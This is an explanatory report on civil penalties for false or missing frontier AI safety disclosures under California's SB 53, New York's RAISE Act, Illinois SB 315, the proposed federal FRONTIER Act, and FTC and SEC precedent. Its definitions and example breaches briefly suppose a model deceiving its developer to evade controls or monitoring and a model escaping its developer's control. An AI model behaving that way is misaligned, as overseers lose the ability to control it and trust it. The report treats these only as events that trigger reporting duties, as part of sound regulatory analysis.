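# Setting civil penalties for false or missing frontier AI safety disclosures

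## What frontier AI developers must disclose and how a breach is penalised

Frontier AI disclosure laws require the companies that train the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the government and tell the truth about both. California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, about a year after he vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047 (Bloomberg Government, *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*). It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

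New York has passed a law very similar to California's. In the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the New York State Legislature repealed the version it had passed in 2025 and replaced it with a text much closer to California's. The new text is not yet in force. Its effective date was still January 1, 2027 when Public.Law checked *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) on November 10, 2026.

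Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee described the bill as prescribing no particular standards for the disclosures; developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The state can therefore penalise a developer for a bad or missing account of its safety work, or for failing to do what its published plan promised. It does this through a civil penalty, which is money a company must pay the government for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction.

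### Who the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) set the same thresholds for coverage in almost the same words. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York's act also limits coverage to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

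Some duties bind every frontier developer and others bind only large ones, but the penalties apply only to large developers. The penalty clause of SB 53, section 22757.15 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full act, names only large frontier developers, and New York's clause does the same. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must still report incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it faces no fine under either clause if it breaches these duties. Both acts preserve remedies under other laws, so the company could still face action under those. The gap may be deliberate, since the California legislature's findings mention sparing smaller companies, but a drafter who copies the clause should know that it leaves this gap.

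The thresholds may also change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists January 1, 2027 as the first due date.

### What a developer must publish, file and report

Most of the duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct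 that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer describes how it assesses and limits these risks. The California Legislature listed ten subjects it must cover, including the capability thresholds that signal danger, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and the risks of the company's internal use. New York lists the same subjects but requires the developer to describe them "in detail". Both states also require the developer to "comply with" the framework, which makes an otherwise voluntary safety plan enforceable.

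The transparency report accompanies each release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer need only list a contact mechanism, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It may include all this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a model.

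Release here means making the model available to third parties, so a model that a company runs only in-house doesn't require a transparency report. Both states cover that case with a separate, confidential filing that periodically summarises any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents. The term covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only where death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model escapes control without injuring anyone or causing a catastrophe, the developer therefore has to report it only if the model used that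 kind of deception.

| Duty | Who owes it | California, SB 53 (in force) | New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Review yearly; publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Same |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | Before or at release | Same |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office agrees to |
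| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination, or of facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Incident posing imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Same |
| Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | Large frontier developers | No such duty | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state; renew at least every two years |

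California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, counted from the day they discover it. New York gives them 72 hours, counted either from discovery or from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Both states excuse a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. They also allow redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, provided that the developer explains them and keeps the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator can later find out what the public version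 left out.

### Four kinds of breach

The penalty clauses in California and New York reach the same four breaches, the latter in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). An example of each:

- A missing or late document: a company releases a frontier model on Monday and posts the transparency report three weeks later.
- An unreported incident: engineers confirm that a model in ordinary use deceived the company's monitoring and sharply raised the risk of catastrophe, and nobody tells the state.
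- A false statement: a company announces that outside experts tested its model for help with biological weapons, when no such test took place.
- A departure from the framework: a company's framework promises certain safeguards for any model above a danger threshold, and the company releases such a model without them.

The clauses refer to a "compliant" document, so a published framework that skips a required subject can count as missing. Some breaches are also easier to notice than others. Anyone can see that a transparency report is absent from a company's website. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests in both states, and an outsider cannot tell whether a company had no incidents or failed to report one. California relies partly on employees to reveal violations, and SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks from retaliation if they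 do.

Departures from the framework are harder to judge because the company wrote the rule it is accused of breaking. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had departed from its framework with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked, and conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on proxy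 tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the dispute has no official answer yet.

If a company's own reading of its framework settles disputes about what it promised, vague promises become the easiest way to comply. Read literally, the 30-day rule would also let a developer amend its framework, release the model and publish the amendment some weeks later. The ban on false statements limits this somewhat, since a company that breaks a clear commitment and then claims to have kept it has committed two breaches, and the false claim is often easier to prove than the underlying conduct.

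### Who decides the size of a penalty

The legislature caps the penalty that a court or agency may impose. News reports often confuse this cap with what a company is likely to pay. SB 53's cap is $1 million per violation, while New York's rises to $3 million after a first violation.

A per-violation cap applies once to each breach, however long it lasts, while a per-day cap applies again for every day until the company corrects the breach. If a report is 20 days late and the cap is $1 million, a court could impose at most $1 million under a per-violation cap and $20 million under a per-day cap.

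An enforcer then decides whether to sue and under which laws. Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty, and the RAISE Act rules out private lawsuits over its violations. California's attorney general can also use laws that are not specific to AI. The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

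A court usually sets the penalty. In both states it must base the amount on the severity of the violation, but neither act defines "severity". New York leaves one smaller penalty to an agency. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), an office within the Department of Financial Services may, after notice and a hearing, charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it.

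Severity presumably leaves room to consider whether the violator knew it was breaking the rule, was reckless, was negligent or was blameless, but neither penalty clause grades the fine by these states of mind. The good-faith exception for false statements takes some account of them. It covers only statements that are both honest and reasonable, so a careless false claim is a breach, as a lie is. The clauses contain no comparable exception for late documents, unreported incidents or departures from a framework. On their face, these breaches carry strict liability, meaning liability regardless of the violator's state of mind.

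A case can lead to a compliance order or disgorgement as well as a financial penalty. A compliance order is a binding instruction from a court or agency to do or stop doing something, such as publishing a missing report. Disgorgement is a court order to give up the profits made by breaking the law, so its size depends on the gain rather than on a statutory cap. California's suit against OpenAI seeks both, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53's penalty clause provides for neither.

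### Why the amounts matter in Congress

Congress can end state fines by preempting, or displacing, the laws that impose them. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a narrower proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to most affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315.

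A federal standard could remove the state fines without replacing them, keep them alongside the federal duties, or replace them with federal fines. The draft does the last, and counts each day as a separate violation. It would also change what counts as a breach, which a comparison of maximum fines alone would miss. Its definition of a critical safety incident requires no actual harm but omits models that deceive their developers.

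### What a drafter has to settle

Anyone who writes or judges a penalty clause, state or federal, has to answer five questions:

- How much? The cap has to be large enough to matter to a company whose revenue may be a hundred times the $500 million threshold.
- On what base? The cap can be a fixed number of dollars, or a share of revenue, of training cost or of what the company gained.
- For which state of mind? A clause can charge the same for a lie and a clerical slip, or set separate tiers.
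- With what orders? A fine alone does not produce the missing document or install the missing safeguard.
- Counted how? One misleading report might be one violation, or one for each false sentence, each model or each day that it stays online. SB 53 does not define "violation", so a court would have to decide.

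## What state AI laws and federal bills allow as a fine

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists the four breaches and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which excludes district attorneys and city attorneys. The section has no minimum penalty and no formula for calculating one, so a judge could set a $5,000 penalty for a report filed one day late. The cap also does not rise with inflation, so its real value will fall every year until the legislature amends it.

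California had considered more complex penalties. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have tied its fine to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and earlier versions of SB 53 had several penalty tiers.

The clause fines only the breaches it lists, so a few duties in the act carry no fine. For example, a developer that redacts its framework must keep the full text for five years. Discarding that text is not a failure to publish, a false statement or an unreported incident, and it departs from the framework only if the framework itself promised to keep records. Neither state clause covers smaller frontier developers, but the main federal bill does.

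### New York's two caps

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427*, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Those figures are a tenth of what lawmakers first approved. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers, who then passed the amended text with the lower caps. The deal made the first-violation cap the same as California's but kept the cap for later violations three times as high, which is now the main difference between the two states' fines.

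Section 1427 does not define a subsequent violation. This matters if the attorney general proves four breaches in one lawsuit against a company that no court has penalised before. If "subsequent" means any breach that came after another, the maximum penalty is $10 million, made up of $1 million for the first breach and $3 million for each of the other three. If the higher cap applies only after a court has found an earlier violation, the maximum is $4 million, or $1 million per breach. The first reading fits the text better, because the text does not mention an earlier judgment. A company would probably argue that the higher cap is for those who keep violating the law after a warning. A drafter can prevent the dispute by adding words such as "after a final judgment for an earlier violation".

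The section also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. This right has limited effect because none of the four breaches requires the state to prove that the developer caused harm. A company that hid an incident has committed the breach even if a malicious user caused the incident. The argument could still lower the fine if the court treats the resulting harm as part of the breach's severity.

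New York's separate charge of $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement would total $365,000 over a full year. The charge does not apply to a missing framework, a missing transparency report or an unreported incident, so the RAISE Act does not impose daily fines for safety disclosure violations.

The two New York penalties may overlap. Section 1427 covers any "compliant document" that the article requires a developer to publish or transmit, and the disclosure statement is arguably such a document. If so, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million over a statement for which the agency has already penalised the developer $1,000 a day.

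From January 1, 2027, a company that releases a model nationwide without a transparency report will break both state laws and could be penalized under each. The maximum combined penalty for a first offence will be $2 million, half to each state, or $4 million if New York counts the breach as a subsequent one.

### Illinois

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026, and the bill was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared it with other state laws in June. The Forum put the bill's maximum penalty for subsequent violations at $3 million, the same as New York's. The bill would also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and keep their filings on ownership and business information current. Large developers would need independent third-party audits, which neither California nor New York requires. If failing to hire an auditor is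 itself punishable, Illinois would penalize a kind of violation that the other two states do not.

By July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office listed SB 315 among the state "statutes" that her federal bill was aimed at.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. The duties in section 4 are similar to those in the state laws. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive the reports and write the detailed rules.

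The main penalty is in section 4(j) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A frontier developer that violates any part of section 4 owes up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. California's SB 53 has the same dollar figure, but a company that went a year without publishing a framework would face at most $1 million under SB 53, if the court counted one violation, and up to $365 million under the bill.

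New York's higher cap for repeat offenders exceeds the federal maximum only for breaches of one or two days. A second offence that lasts two days could cost up to $3 million in New York and $2 million under the federal bill. The maximums are equal at three days, and the federal one is larger after that.

The Future of Privacy Forum, by contrast, suggested that the same formula, as it appeared in the June discussion draft, might be less stringent than the state laws. Those laws do not clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day, so an enforcer might charge several violations in one day. The federal formula also allows this, because its cap applies to each violation and its daily rule only adds to the number of violations. A company that has failed to publish its framework and has also failed to report an incident commits two violations every day, with a combined daily maximum of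 $2 million. State law could produce a larger total if a court split one continuing breach into many violations, but no court has yet interpreted either state clause that way.

#### Which companies and which breaches

The bill's penalty applies to every frontier developer, including those it does not classify as large. Smaller developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they face the daily fine for violations. Because the maximum fine does not depend on company size, a company with $10 million in annual revenue that failed to report an incident for ten days could owe a year's revenue, the same maximum that a company with $50 billion would face.

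The bill also defines large developers differently, as those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The spending test covers companies that invest heavily before they sell much. A laboratory that spent $3 billion over three years and earned $100 million would escape the state fines because its revenue never reached $500 million in a year. Under the bill, it would have to publish a framework, follow it, hire an outside auditor and register with the government.

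Section 4(j) covers all of section 4, so its fine applies to more duties than the fines in the state laws do. A developer would violate it by destroying redacted text before the five years are up, or by failing to commission the annual audit of whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor must describe any material departures from the framework, and the developer must send a redacted copy of the report to the US Attorney General and to the state attorneys general who have signed up for it. Enforcers under the state laws have to learn of such departures from employees or through their own investigations.

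The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only "knowingly" inaccurate or misleading statements in a transparency report. If a chief executive falsely announced at a press conference that outside experts had tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, the company could owe a fine in California. It would owe none under this part of the bill unless it repeated the claim in the report.

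A judge would also have less guidance on the amount. The state clauses at least require a court to consider severity, whereas section 4(j) sets a maximum and lists no factors. This omission matters more with a daily cap because the range is so wide. For a 90-day breach, the court could set any fine from nothing to $90 million.

#### The registration penalty

Large developers would also have to file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. Section 4(k)(6) sets a $10,000 penalty for each day a company operates without a current statement. The same penalty applies to false information in the statement and to late payment of the fee. The $10,000 is a fixed sum, while the other federal amount is a maximum. Over a year it comes to $3.65 million, ten times New York's charge for a similar failure.

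The drafting has the same overlap as New York's. The registration requirement is in section 4, so under the literal text a company that fails to register is liable for $10,000 a day under one subsection and up to $1 million a day under another. Courts usually apply a specific provision over a general one, which would favor the lower figure. A sentence excluding registration failures from section 4(j) would remove the doubt.

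The bill has two further penalties outside section 4. According to a summary from Trahan's office, section 5 would penalise very large developers up to $1 million per violation per day for breaching the independent verification rules. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Disobeying an emergency order that restricts a dangerous model would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

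#### Who could sue

The US Attorney General could sue for the section 4(j) penalty and for an injunction, a court order to comply. A state attorney general could do the same after opting in to receive developers' incident and risk reports from the Under Secretary. This opt-in depends on federal rules that the Under Secretary "may" write under the bill. An administration that disliked state enforcement could presumably delay it by not writing the rules.

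A state that has opted in must normally notify the federal government before it sues, and the US Attorney General may then intervene. If the Attorney General files a separate action over the same violations, the state's case stops while the federal one is pending. The state's case resumes if the court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. The bill has no rule for what happens to the state's case after a federal settlement, so a small settlement might end a stronger state claim.

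The July text also contains a cross-reference error. It bars new state suits when the US Attorney General has sued "under subparagraph (A)", but subparagraph (A) lets state attorneys general sue. The reference should be to paragraph (2). A defendant or a state could exploit the error if Congress enacted the text unchanged.

### How the bill grew out of the June draft

The FRONTIER Act's penalty first appeared in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The draft had the same cap of $1 million per violation, the same daily count and the same provision for injunctions at the request of federal or state attorneys general. Between June and July the sponsors left the amount alone and changed what it applied to:

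- The draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue. The bill has no revenue floor for ordinary frontier developers.
- Under the draft a developer had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as in California. The bill gives it 72 hours from the time it has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.
- The bill counts a model's deception of its developer as a possible incident, which the draft did not.
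- The draft had no registration programme. The bill adds one, with its own daily penalty.

Each of these changes creates a breach that the draft would not have penalised. The shorter deadline also starts the daily count earlier. A developer that reported an ordinary incident 20 days after learning of it would have been five days late under the draft, with a maximum penalty of $5 million. Under the bill, it would be 17 days late, with a maximum of $17 million.

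However, the bill loosens one of the draft's rules. The draft required every large developer to submit to a licensed outside verifier every six months. The bill keeps licensed verifiers only for very large developers and requires the annual compliance audit for other large developers.

### What preemption would do to the state fines

State fines depend on state duties, so if Congress preempts California's requirement to publish a framework, the $1 million penalty for not publishing one will no longer apply. The federal sponsors have proposed three versions of preemption in six months, and each would affect the state fines differently.

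The June draft's ban on enforcing state laws about AI development would have lasted three years. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the draft's transparency and audit duties would lapse on the same schedule unless Congress renewed them. State fines would have been unenforceable during those three years and presumably enforceable again afterwards. It is less clear whether a breach during that period could have been penalized if it came to light after the federal duty expired, since the state duty was not enforceable when the breach occurred. A temporary preemption clause needs a rule for such cases.

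The draft would also have affected state laws that it did not replace. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Trahan's office had named two California laws that preemption would affect, AB 2013, on summaries of training data, and parts of SB 942, on watermarking AI content, whereas the office said the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. This difference helps explain why someone could favour the federal fines and still oppose the draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but judged it net-negative as written because of its sweeping preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the three-year freeze and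 expected technology companies to use it in court against state laws.

Section 9 of the July bill is narrower and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If "new" means adopted after the federal act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would keep their fines, since both would already be law. If it means beyond the federal obligations, Section 9 could override parts of both laws. Trahan's office described the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the sponsors evidently intended it to displace at least some of those statutes' requirements. A company contesting a state fine would cite that description, while the state would rely on the bill's text.

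If the July clause displaced the state duties, the total exposure for a missing document would rise from a few million dollars to $1 million a day. For a false statement outside a transparency report, the AI-specific fine could fall from $1 million to nothing. Large developers would also have a year after enactment to publish a framework under federal law, so if preemption began on the day of enactment, no government could fine a company for a missing framework during that year. A drafter can avoid this gap by delaying preemption of each state duty until the corresponding federal duty applies.

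General laws would survive under both versions, so California could still bring suits like its November case against OpenAI.

#### The November change

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described the main change as a switch to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would stand. The article did not cover the fines, so it doesn't show whether the penalty amounts have changed. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised to release the full bill text later. Until then, the July figures are the latest in statutory language.

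A federal floor would be easy to apply to some duties. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is weaker than the July bill's 72-hour deadline, and New York's is about the same as the bill's. Both states' bans on false statements are broader than the bill's, so there is a good argument that those bans, and the fines that enforce them, would survive.

The fines are harder to compare. New York's $3 million cap is more protective than the federal one for a two-day breach but less protective for a two-week breach. It is also unclear whether a court should compare whole statutes or single duties. SB 53 as a whole might look less protective than the federal bill because it requires no audits, even though its rule on false statements is stronger. Where a state duty survives alongside an identical federal one, a company could owe both fines for the same omission unless the federal bill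 offsets one against the other. The bill's final text should settle all three points.

### Where each text stands

Of these measures, only SB 53 had safety-disclosure fines that were clearly enforceable at the start of December 2026. The RAISE Act's fines take effect on January 1, 2027.

The federal texts have no legal force. The sponsors split up the June draft instead of filing it as a single bill, and 11 of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July without reaching the floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. That month, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces could be combined for a floor vote in December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it lapses and must be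 reintroduced.

Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). These majorities fall short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules but considered the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. In February, the administration's intergovernmental affairs office declared itself "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers, and the bill died in the state senate.

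The executive branch can also challenge the state fines without Congress. A December 2025 executive order directed a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws. The order does not cancel any state penalty by itself, because the task force has to win in court.

The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Amount | Unit | Enforcer | Injunction power | Legal status |
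|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Up to $1 million | Each violation | State Attorney General only | None in the penalty clause | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act, section 1427 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | First violation, then each subsequent one | State attorney general | None in section 1427 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act, disclosure statement | $1,000 | Each day | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Separate from the daily charge | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
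| Illinois, SB 315 | Up to $3 million | Each subsequent violation | Not given in the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison | Not given in the Forum's comparison | Awaiting signature in June 2026; Trahan's office listed it as a statute in July |
| Great American AI Act | Up to $1 million | Each violation, each day | Federal and state attorneys general | Yes | Discussion draft of June 2026; sponsors split it into separate bills |
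| FRONTIER Act, section 4(j) | Up to $1 million | Each violation, each day | US Attorney General and opted-in state attorneys general | Yes | Introduced July 23, 2026; not enacted; updated text not yet released |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(k)(6) | $10,000 | Each day without valid registration | US Attorney General and opted-in state attorneys general | Yes, through section 4(j) | Same bill |

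## How the FTC and the SEC penalise false or missing statements

For decades, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has penalised companies for false statements to consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has penalised them for false statements to investors. Both can already act against an AI developer, though neither has a rule about catastrophic risk. If a developer falsely claimed that outside experts had tested its model for help with biological weapons, the FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The SEC would have to show that the claim mattered to people buying or selling the company's securities, which include the shares a private company sells to its backers. California does not have to prove either point under SB 53.

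### Why a first deception usually carries no FTC fine

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", but the FTC normally can't get a civil penalty from a company just for breaking that ban, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in a note to advertisers. The ban covers almost every kind of consumer business, so a company may not know in advance which claims the FTC will find deceptive. Congress reserved civil penalties for companies that have had a more specific warning.

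A first case therefore usually ends in an order. If the FTC brings the case before its own administrative judge, it can obtain only a cease-and-desist order, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). To recover money, it must then sue separately in federal court within three years of the violation and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

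A company can become liable for a civil penalty in three ways:

- It breaks an existing order. Most such orders are settlements, in which the company promises to stop a practice without admitting that it broke the law. The FTC does not have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the order.
- It breaks an FTC rule, and it either knew that the rule prohibited the conduct or should have known from the circumstances. The statute calls this "knowledge fairly implied". The National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) gives examples such as the rules on telemarketing, "Made in USA" labels, and reviews and testimonials.
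- It does something that the FTC has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else, and it actually knows that the practice is unlawful. The FTC creates that knowledge by sending companies a "notice of penalty offenses", which summarises the earlier decisions. A settlement with another company cannot support such a notice.

The FTC can send these notices in bulk. In October 2021 it sent one about fake reviews and misleading endorsements to more than 700 companies. In April 2023 it sent another to almost 700 marketers, mainly of health products, warning them against misrepresenting the evidence behind a product claim. An AI developer that received this notice and then falsely claimed to have run a safety test could arguably owe a fine for its first false claim. The developer would probably reply that the old decisions cited in the notice concerned very different products.

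#### The amount in 2026

All three have the same cap of $53,088 per violation (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025), which the FTC set on January 17, 2025 (FTC, 2025). Each day of a continuing failure to comply counts as a separate violation, so a year-long breach could cost up to about $19.4 million.

Federal agencies normally raise their penalty caps for inflation every January, but they did not in 2026. The SEC's *No Adjustment to Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2026) explains that a government shutdown stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price index that the formula depends on, and that the White House budget office cancelled the adjustment in April. Even an indexed penalty can therefore lose value if the statute specifies a single month's data and provides no substitute.

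When a court sets a penalty for breaching a rule or notice, the FTC Act requires it to consider the company's culpability, past violations and ability to pay, the penalty's effect on its ability to stay in business, and anything else that justice requires. SB 53 mentions only the severity of the violation.

Congress can also attach these fines to a new duty without writing a penalty clause, by providing that a breach "shall be treated as" a violation of an FTC rule, as it did for children's online privacy and online subscriptions. A federal AI disclosure law drafted this way would let the FTC seek penalties for a first breach. The $53,088 cap and the knowledge requirement would also apply, so a developer that missed a deadline through an honest and reasonable mistake might owe nothing.

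### How AMG Capital cut back the FTC's power to recover money

For decades the FTC had another way to make a first offender pay. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a court for a permanent injunction, and courts would also order the offender to return the money made from the deception. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The trial court had ordered Scott Tucker, a payday lender, to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement over deceptive loans. The Supreme Court held that section 13(b) authorises neither remedy and reversed the award.

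The FTC can still recover money for consumers through the slower suit that follows a cease-and-desist order, or by suing directly over a rule violation. These suits work poorly for AI safety claims because they provide refunds and damages. A subscriber who paid $20 a month for a chatbot got a working chatbot, and it is hard to say how much of that $20 they paid because of a false statement about biological weapons.

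*AMG* also shows that a power to grant injunctions may not include a power to order disgorgement. The FTC had won disgorgement for years by relying on the word "injunction", until the Supreme Court ruled that the word did not authorize it. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal proposal, lets government lawyers seek an injunction when developers break their disclosure duties. If Congress also wants developers to give up their profits, it would be safest to say so in the bill.

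### The Facebook order case

The largest penalty for breaking an FTC order came from a case that Facebook had first settled without a fine. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of telling users that they could keep their information private and then letting others see it. The resulting order, final in 2012, barred Facebook from misrepresenting how far users could control their data and required a privacy programme.

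In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for breaking that order. The government alleged, among other things, that Facebook had let apps collect data about users' friends despite its privacy settings, and had targeted advertising using phone numbers that people gave for account security. The Justice Department filed the case and the settlement together in federal court, and a judge approved the settlement in April 2020. Facebook also accepted a new 20-year order that requires an independent privacy committee on its board and regular compliance certifications from its chief executive.

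Facebook's $5 billion penalty was about 9% of its 2018 revenue of nearly $56 billion. The cap at the time was $42,530 per violation, so the penalty equalled the maximum for roughly 117,600 violations, far fewer than the hundreds of millions of users Facebook had in North America alone. A low per-violation cap can support a very large fine if a court can count each affected person as a violation. An AI safety framework has no comparable unit for counting violations, because a company publishes it once for everybody.

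The FTC's commissioners approved the Facebook settlement by three votes to two. The majority argued that it achieved more than the FTC could expect to win at trial. The dissenters, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, thought it left Facebook's incentives and leadership largely unchanged, and Slaughter would have taken the company to court. Both sides may have been right, since a penalty can be the largest a regulator could realistically get and still be too small to change a company's behaviour.

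Delay is the more serious problem for a disclosure law. Almost eight years passed between the FTC's first complaint and the fine. A developer could release many generations of models in that time, and if the law fines only the second deception, false safety claims about the first generation would go unpenalised.

### The SEC's three tiers

The SEC can seek a fine for a first violation. In the agency's early years, its only statutory remedy was an injunction, but Congress gave it broad power to seek monetary penalties in 1990, according to the Supreme Court's decision in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). Congress graded the fines by the seriousness of the violation.

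The table shows the caps on penalties imposed since January 15, 2025, when the SEC sues a company in federal court under the Securities Exchange Act.

| Tier | What the SEC must prove | Cap per violation for a company |
|---|---|---|
| First | A violation of the securities laws | $118,225 |
| Second | A violation involving fraud, deceit, manipulation, or deliberate or reckless disregard of a regulatory requirement | $591,127 |
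| Third | The same as the second tier, plus substantial losses to other people or a significant risk of them | $1,182,251 |

The company's state of mind can move a violation from the first tier to the second, and harm or the risk of harm can move it from the second to the third. A careless company's late filing therefore stays in the first tier even if investors lose money, and a deliberate lie stays in the second if it put nobody's money at risk.

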